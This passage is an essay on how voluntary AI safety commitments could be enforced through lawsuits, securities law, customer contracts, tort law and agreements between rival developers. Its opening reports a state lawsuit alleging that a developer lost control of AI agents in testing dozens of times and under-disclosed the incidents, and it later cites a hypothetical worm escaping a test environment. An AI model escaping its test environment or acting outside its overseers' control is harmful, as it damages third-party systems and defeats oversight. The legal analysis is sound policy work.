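California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a company's voluntary statements about safety can create liability even when no one has a contract to enforce them.

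OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The case shows how little a promisee may learn without a right to inspect. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI answered with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its technical report that a monitoring alert revealed the attack, while Bonta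 writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. A bank with inspection rights could have treated a refusal to hand over the logs as a breach in itself.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, largely because the company had sent so many misleading communications.

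The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. The order could matter more than the money because it would give California a definite promise that a judge could enforce. But suing over public assurances may lead other developers to give fewer of them. Senate Bill 53 limits that response by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

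### Investors

People who buy shares in a newly listed developer get protection much like a lender's strict representation. If the company's registration statement, the filing that includes the prospectus, contained a material misstatement or misleading omission, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them recover losses from the company without proving that it knew.

Developers often phrase what they tell investors about safety as opinion, such as a belief that their safeguards are adequate. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it was formed. A developer that called its safeguards adequate without mentioning that nobody had tested them might be liable. This comes close to the process-based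 representation drafted earlier.

The damages depend on the share price. An investor who paid $100 for a share now worth $70 can claim up to $30, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. If a reckless release pushes the price to $130, the investor has no loss to recover. The claims also concern what was true at the time of the offering and expire no more than three years later, so they can't replace a continuing promise.

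Delaware law also lets shareholders in a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the company's public benefit. In a listed company, they need only $2 million of shares, or 2% of the shares if that is worth less. A charity could buy that many shares in Anthropic. However, courts give directors wide discretion over this balance, provided they are informed and have no conflict of interest. A suit might succeed if the board had never looked at a model's test results, but probably not if it had looked and decided to go ahead.

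Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to counter pressure from shareholders. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors, but Anthropic only has to consult them about changes to its safety policy. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust can influence who makes decisions, but it doesn't hold a promise that it could enforce in court.

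### Customers

Customers have contracts with developers, and a large customer can ask for unusual terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to include terms in their language model contracts requiring the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a supplier doesn't comply after a reasonable period to cure the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. An agency could attach the same remedies to a promise to test for biological risks or report incidents.

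A federal customer would also have a strong remedy against a false safety certificate. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly uses a material falsehood to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss. Whistleblowers can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which would give a developer's staff a reason to report false certificates.

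Most customers want a product that works and keeps their data private, so they have little reason to pay for promises that protect strangers. Small customers mostly accept standard terms, which the developer can often change. Even a government may want fewer limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, then moved to end its dealings with the company when it refused.

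### The public

Anyone injured by a developer's carelessness may be able to sue for negligence, even without a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If most developers test for a danger before release, one that skips the test will find it harder to defend itself. Voluntary frameworks could therefore put some pressure on companies that never adopted them, provided enough other developers follow them.

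In one of their examples, published two years before the Hugging Face attack, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They think the company could plausibly be liable under existing law, and that developers who have publicly warned about misuse would find it harder to call such harm unforeseeable.

They still regard negligence law as a supplement to regulation. A victim has to trace the injury to a particular developer's carelessness, which is difficult if the victim never learns that a thief used AI to steal a bank password. Cases can take years. And a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

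States can also bring these claims. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on claims including negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. A judgment against an executive might deter more than a fine the company could easily pay.

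In a broader case, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026 (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Private plaintiffs under this California law must themselves have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This is a serious argument, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue an insurer after spending staff time responding to the insurer's policy. Even if the nonprofits can sue, they still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry.

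Their suit also doesn't enforce any particular safety commitment, since they want to stop the companies whether or not those companies kept their promises. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. As in the California suit, the plaintiffs used candid statements as evidence. A contract could protect the developer's reports to its evaluator from use in unrelated lawsuits, though a court might not respect that.

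### Rivals

Promises between rival developers would best answer the objection that a developer shouldn't pause alone. Each promise would be consideration for the others, and each developer would be bound only while the others complied. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic did delay training on its own in November 2026, but only for about six weeks.

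In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The statement doesn't commit any company to anything, although one signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

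In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn $3 billion if both wait for safeguards and $1 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $4 billion and the other earns nothing. Each earns $1 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does, so without a contract that commits them to wait, both rush and earn $1 billion each instead of $3 billion.

Suppose two rival developers sign a contract under which either must pay $2 billion if it rushes while the other waits. Rushing would then earn $4 billion minus the $2 billion payment, less than the $3 billion from waiting, so both wait. If the rival refuses to sign, the contract never takes effect and the developer that offered it loses nothing. But if cheating has only a 50% chance of being discovered, the expected payment drops to $1 billion and cheating earns as much as waiting. If the chance is any lower, cheating earns more and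 the contract no longer deters it.

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) studied a fuller version of this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, developers race for supremacy in an area of AI, and unsafe ones move faster but risk a disaster. When that risk is low, punishing every unsafe developer can backfire by holding back useful innovation. They instead let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and punished only those who signed and then cheated. This led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they considered.

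That result supports making voluntary promises enforceable, but it comes from simulated developers that copy strategies that worked well for others. Half a dozen real companies, which may get only one chance at a dangerous release, could behave very differently. The result also depends on someone catching and punishing developers that break their promises.

In a contract between real developers, a single breach of a conditional promise could free everyone else in the industry to rush, much as a cross-default clause lets one default trigger others. False suspicion of a breach could do the same. The contract should therefore release the other developers only after a shared evaluator confirms the breach, only from the matching promise, and only until the offender complies again. Promises that put a developer at little disadvantage when rivals cheat, such as minimum safety staffing, should stay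 in force throughout.

### Competition law

Agreements between rivals to delay products can be illegal, even if the rivals have good motives. American courts treat some agreements, such as most price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement harms competition overall. Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for safety cooperation, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Regulators could also announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

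The rule of reason might protect shared research and testing, but it would offer less protection for an agreement to slow down. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the belief that competition itself is harmful can't justify restricting it. Developers who agreed to delay releases because racing is dangerous would make a similar argument.

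Competition authorities have reasons to be suspicious of safety agreements between AI developers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled without admitting to it. AI developers could likewise use a safety agreement to avoid competing on safeguards, or to exclude smaller companies that can't afford the tests.

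Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and will need government support. In his September essay, he proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Such agreements would be safest if a statute authorised them and a public agency supervised them.

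The leaders of the three best-known developers disagree about what that supervisor should look like, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one for American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling in the market. Altman has proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models as leverage.

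Hassabis's version is closest to a contract among rivals. The stockbrokers' body, FINRA, can fine its members or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most changes to its rules. Similar approval for an AI body would address competition law and the risk that developers quietly agree to weaken their own standards. But if reviews begin as voluntary, a reckless developer could stay out during the period when the others would most need it to join.

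### Comparing the possible promisees

| Promisee | Standing | Information | Motive to enforce | Power to waive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenders | Contract | Certificates, inspections and any evaluator they appoint | Repayment | Lenders' vote, often for a fee |
| California and New York | State law, through the attorney general | Published frameworks, incident reports and subpoenas | Public safety and political pressure | The attorney general can settle or not sue, and developers can rewrite their frameworks |
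| European Commission | AI Act | Frameworks, model reports and demands for documents | Public safety, weighed against Europe's wish for a strong AI industry | The Commission can choose not to fine |
| Attorneys general in OpenAI's restructuring | Signed terms and charity law | Regular meetings and advance notice | OpenAI's charitable mission | They can agree to new terms |
| Investors | Securities and company law | Prospectus and later filings | Mostly the share price | They can settle their own claims |
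| Customers | Their own contracts | Whatever they negotiate | A reliable product | Each can waive its own terms |
| The public | Usually an injury or lost money | Little before a lawsuit | Strong, but spread across many people | Plaintiffs can settle only their own claims |
| Rival developers | A mutual contract, if competition law allows it | Expert judgement, but little access | Strong, though partly to hinder a competitor | All of them could agree to weaken the terms |

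A government is the most natural holder of a promise not to release a dangerous model, because its job includes protecting people who have no contract with the developer. California's experience suggests that a government should negotiate access for an evaluator in advance instead of relying on subpoenas after an accident. In exchange, it could offer developers benefits such as federal contracts, data centre permits or legal protection for coordinated delays. Granting these in stages would preserve its bargaining power.

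Governments also change their minds, and an attorney general who wants the industry's support may not enforce a promise. A second promisee with a separate right to sue, such as the public trustee suggested for the hypothetical loan, would make it less likely that the promise goes unenforced. The government could still approve routine changes alone, but loosening a capability threshold should require public notice and then the consent of both promisees.
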